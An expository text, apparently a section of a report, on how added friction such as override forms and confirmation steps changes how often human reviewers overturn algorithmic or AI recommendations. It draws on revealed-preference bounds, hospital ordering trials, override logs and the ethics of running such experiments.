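Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, developed a method for choices like this, which depend on a default or some other feature that shouldn't matter. If nobody moves in the opposite direction to the friction, the cases divide as follows:

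| What the reviewer would do | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reject, whichever choice is harder | 5% |
| Accept, whichever choice is harder | 70% |
| Take the easier choice | 25% |

Reviewers disagree with the recommendation in 5% of cases and agree in 70%. Their opinion in the other 25% is unknown, so the underlying disagreement rate is between 5% and 30%.

A single estimate requires another assumption. If reviewers disagree as often in the unknown cases as in the rest, underlying disagreement is 5 / 75, or 6.7%. But reviewers probably take the easier choice mostly when the evidence is weak, and they might disagree in about half of those cases, which would make underlying disagreement 17.5%.

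Goldin and Reck expect the assumption behind the 6.7% to fail in many settings. They suggest applying the assumption separately to groups of similar people, here perhaps new and experienced reviewers. They also suggest varying how easily the interface sways people, for instance by having some of them remember a ten-digit number. If more people then take the easier choice, the change helps to reveal what those people prefer.

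If some reviewers do the opposite of what the interface encourages, the range widens to 0–35%. The method also can't detect pressure that is the same in both versions. A reviewer who is afraid to contradict the software may accept its recommendation even when accepting requires a written reason, and the method will count her as agreeing.

In *Time is Knowledge*, Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) tested ways of getting a single number, using an experiment by Serra-Garcia and Szech on COVID-19 vaccination. About 600 people said whether they would get vaccinated. The share declining was 34.2% when the preset answer was to stay unvaccinated, 30.3% when it was to take the vaccine, and 33.5% when there was no preset answer.

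| Method | Predicted share declining with no preset answer |
|---|---|
| Goldin and Reck | 31.5% |
| Average of the two versions with a preset answer | 32.3% |
| Response times | 33.8% |
| Actual result | 33.5% |

The response-time method assumes that people answer faster when they have a stronger preference, and that someone with no preference takes equally long to go along with either preset answer. It estimates the share of people who prefer to decline by finding a time t at which the share who decline within t when declining is preset equals the share who have not accepted within t when accepting is preset. That common share is the estimate.

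The response-time prediction came closest to the actual result, which implied that about 82% of the people who followed the preset answer would rather have stayed unvaccinated. Goldin and Reck's formula pointed to the opposite default. But only about 200 people saw each version, so chance could have moved the actual result by six or seven points either way, far more than the differences between the predictions. In an office, a quick acceptance could also mean that the reviewer didn't read the file.

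A third version in which both choices take equal effort would measure underlying disagreement more directly. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) describes an experiment that tried one way to balance effort. In its main comparison, 64 students had to give a brief written reason each time they accepted or rejected one of an AI's eight writing suggestions, and 65 only had to choose. Requiring reasons for both choices roughly equalises the effort, but justifying an acceptance may still be easier than saying what is wrong with a suggestion.

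### Several levels of friction

Varying the length of the form can show whether small obstacles matter. It may also let the council estimate the override rate with no form, by extending a line through the rates it observes. The table applies this to the careful reviewer in two cases. In the first, the form only raises her threshold. In the second, having a form of any length also makes half of her overrides lapse.

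| How much she minds the form, relative to an error | Override rate: threshold only | Override rate: half also lapse |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| 40% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| No form, according to a straight line | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| No form, actual | 6.2% | 6.2% |

Extrapolating from a straight line works well if friction acts gradually, but it misses half of the overrides if having to fill in any form deters people. The observed rates lie close to a straight line in both columns, so the council could not detect this problem by checking how well the line fits. The council can avoid extrapolating by including some cases with no form.

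Testing several levels of friction also shows which overrides each increase discourages. As the careful reviewer's form goes from none to 20%, 40% and 60%, the share of newly discouraged overrides that would have been right is 55%, then 65%, then 75%. A light form does little harm because it mostly stops doubtful overrides, but a heavy one also stops overrides she was fairly sure about. Imbens and Angrist show that the usual estimate with several levels is a weighted average of the figures for each step. *Marginal Treatment Effects and Monotonicity* (2024) recommends simply comparing the highest and lowest levels, which gives 64% here.

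Obstacles that take more effort to override often differ in other ways too. In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 4,028 hospital staff to three versions of an ordering system. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, one version had no check, another required a click to confirm the patient's identity, and the third required staff to re-enter the patient's initials, gender and age. The click reduced the odds of starting an order for the wrong patient by 16%, and re-entry reduced them by 40%.

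These steps applied to every order, so they were not overrides, but the trial illustrates how hard it is to separate the effect of effort from that of attention. Re-entry took longer than a click, and it also made staff look at who the patient was. Separating the two would have required a step that took just as long without drawing attention to the patient.

Friction can also decrease with practice. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reports that re-entry added an average of 6.2 seconds to each ordering session, but only 4.0 seconds for staff who knew the system better. Researchers who want to relate override rates to friction should therefore measure how long people take throughout the trial.

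### Logs of abandoned overrides

Software can record each time someone clicks "reject", opens the form and then accepts the recommendation, but many systems do not keep these steps. During a trial described in *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, researchers discovered that the hospital's system did not store a doctor's original order when the doctor changed it because of an alert, and they had to redesign the logging to capture it.

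An abandoned click doesn't prove that the reviewer still disagreed. She may have clicked by mistake, opened the form out of curiosity, or changed her mind after rereading the file. More activity doesn't necessarily mean better oversight either, as *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) concludes from interviews with people who use AI agents.

Hospitals can check what such a pattern means by asking the clinicians involved. Adelman and colleagues looked for orders that a clinician cancelled and soon placed again for a different patient, and confirmed that 170 of 223 such events (76%) were wrong-patient errors. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) explains how to build measures like this. Software searches the log every 30 minutes, and researchers phone the clinician while they still remember the event, using questions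 that don't suggest an answer. The researchers then adjust the time limits to exclude false alarms. An office could likewise phone reviewers who abandoned an override and ask why.

Even an accurate log does not record people who never click "reject" because they know what steps follow. If abandoned overrides fall from 40 in the first month of a new form to five in the sixth, reviewers may have learned to complete the form, or they may have stopped trying to override the system. In the Chrome experiment, hardly anyone gave up between the two clicks, but the warning could still have deterred people from making the first.

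### Before and after a redesign

Most organisations change the interface for everyone at once and compare the rates before and after. The emergency department project did this with its re-entry step, and near-miss wrong-patient orders fell by 35% over eight weeks. That is too short a period to tell whether the improvement would last once the step became routine.

The mix of cases may also change. Suppose reviewers override 2% of simple appeals and 12% of complicated ones. If the share of complicated appeals rises from 20% to 50% in the month of a redesign, the override rate rises from 4% to 7% even if the new interface has no effect.

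Comparing cases removes this problem only if the cases are identical. Alerts for the same pair of drugs may have appeared in different circumstances before and after the Boston hospital changed its software. The council could show reviewers the same stored files before and after the redesign, but the reviewers might remember the answers. To avoid this, it could split the files at random, so that each reviewer sees half under the old design and the other half under the new one. It would still need to account for anything reviewers learned in between.

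A comparison group helps separate the effect of a redesign from the effects of events that affect every office. If the override rate rises from 4% to 7% in the office with the redesigned form and from 4% to 5% in an office that kept the old one, the redesign may account for two of the three percentage points. This assumes that the rates in both offices would otherwise have changed by the same amount. A new rule that covers only some cases can sometimes provide a comparison group, as in Albright's study of Kentucky's bail recommendations.

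### Estimating sensitivity and threshold

If the council knows which recommendations are wrong, it can estimate the reviewer's sensitivity and threshold with and without the form. In the model, the careful reviewer's threshold rises from 1.10 to 2.10 while her sensitivity stays at 2. This pattern would suggest that she still recognises the errors but wants more evidence before overriding. If her measured sensitivity fell, it could mean that she reads less carefully or that some of her attempted overrides lapse.

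When overrides are rare, one more or one fewer can noticeably change these estimates. With the form, she overturns only about one of the 900 right recommendations and 14 of the 100 wrong ones, which gives a sensitivity of about 2.0. Overturning two right ones would lower the estimate to about 1.8, and overturning none would make it infinite, so researchers usually have to adjust the counts. The council can get steadier estimates by pooling many cases, but pooling reviewers with different thresholds can distort the result.

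A change in threshold can also have several causes. Reviewers who learn that the software has become more accurate should want stronger evidence before overriding it, even if the form stays the same. Planting many errors leads reviewers to expect them and so to override on weaker evidence. The council can attribute the change to the form only if it compares reviewers whose experience was otherwise the same.

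### When mistakes injure people

An experiment that adds friction may cause errors. In the parking example, the form leads the careful reviewer to accept an average of 32.5 more wrong recommendations per 1,000 cases, although she also overturns about 15 fewer right ones. The council can refund the motorists only if it finds them, and the extra errors are among the acceptances that the experiment doesn't require anyone to check. A hospital can't undo a delay in treatment, and the Philadelphia trial of a near-hard stop ended early because of such delays.

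An organisation that has already decided to simplify an override can choose at random who gets the simpler version first, so nobody faces more friction than before. This can still do harm, because easier overriding also lets through bad overrides, and most of the added overrides could be bad if reviewers are over-eager to override. The effect may also differ greatly between people, since Angelova and colleagues found that a minority of judges improved on the algorithm while most did worse.

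A trial that makes overriding harder can start with the cases that matter least, as Zalando did by first blocking the discounts it expected to perform worst. In a hospital, the investigators could exempt urgent orders, have someone check accepted recommendations before they take effect, and decide in advance how many delays would end the trial. They could also test the form on planted cases in a training system, although clinicians may take more or less care when no patient is waiting.

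A computer simulation can show what to watch for without harming anyone, even if it can't predict how people will behave. In the simulation by Cenacchi and colleagues, the confirmation click led to fewer overrides that would have given patients more care than the AI recommended. If real psychologists responded this way, some patients might not get help that their psychologist thought they needed. A trial should therefore count overrides that increase care separately from those that reduce it.

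Investigators also have to decide what to tell staff. For a trial on wrong-patient orders, Montefiore Einstein planned to explain the purpose to clinicians by email and in the hospital's software, and to assure them that their data would stay confidential and that cooperating carried no risk. Telling people about a trial may change how they behave, which is why secrecy was useful at Zalando. But if a hospital trial is secret, a doctor with a harder override won't know to ask a colleague with an easier one to place an urgent order.
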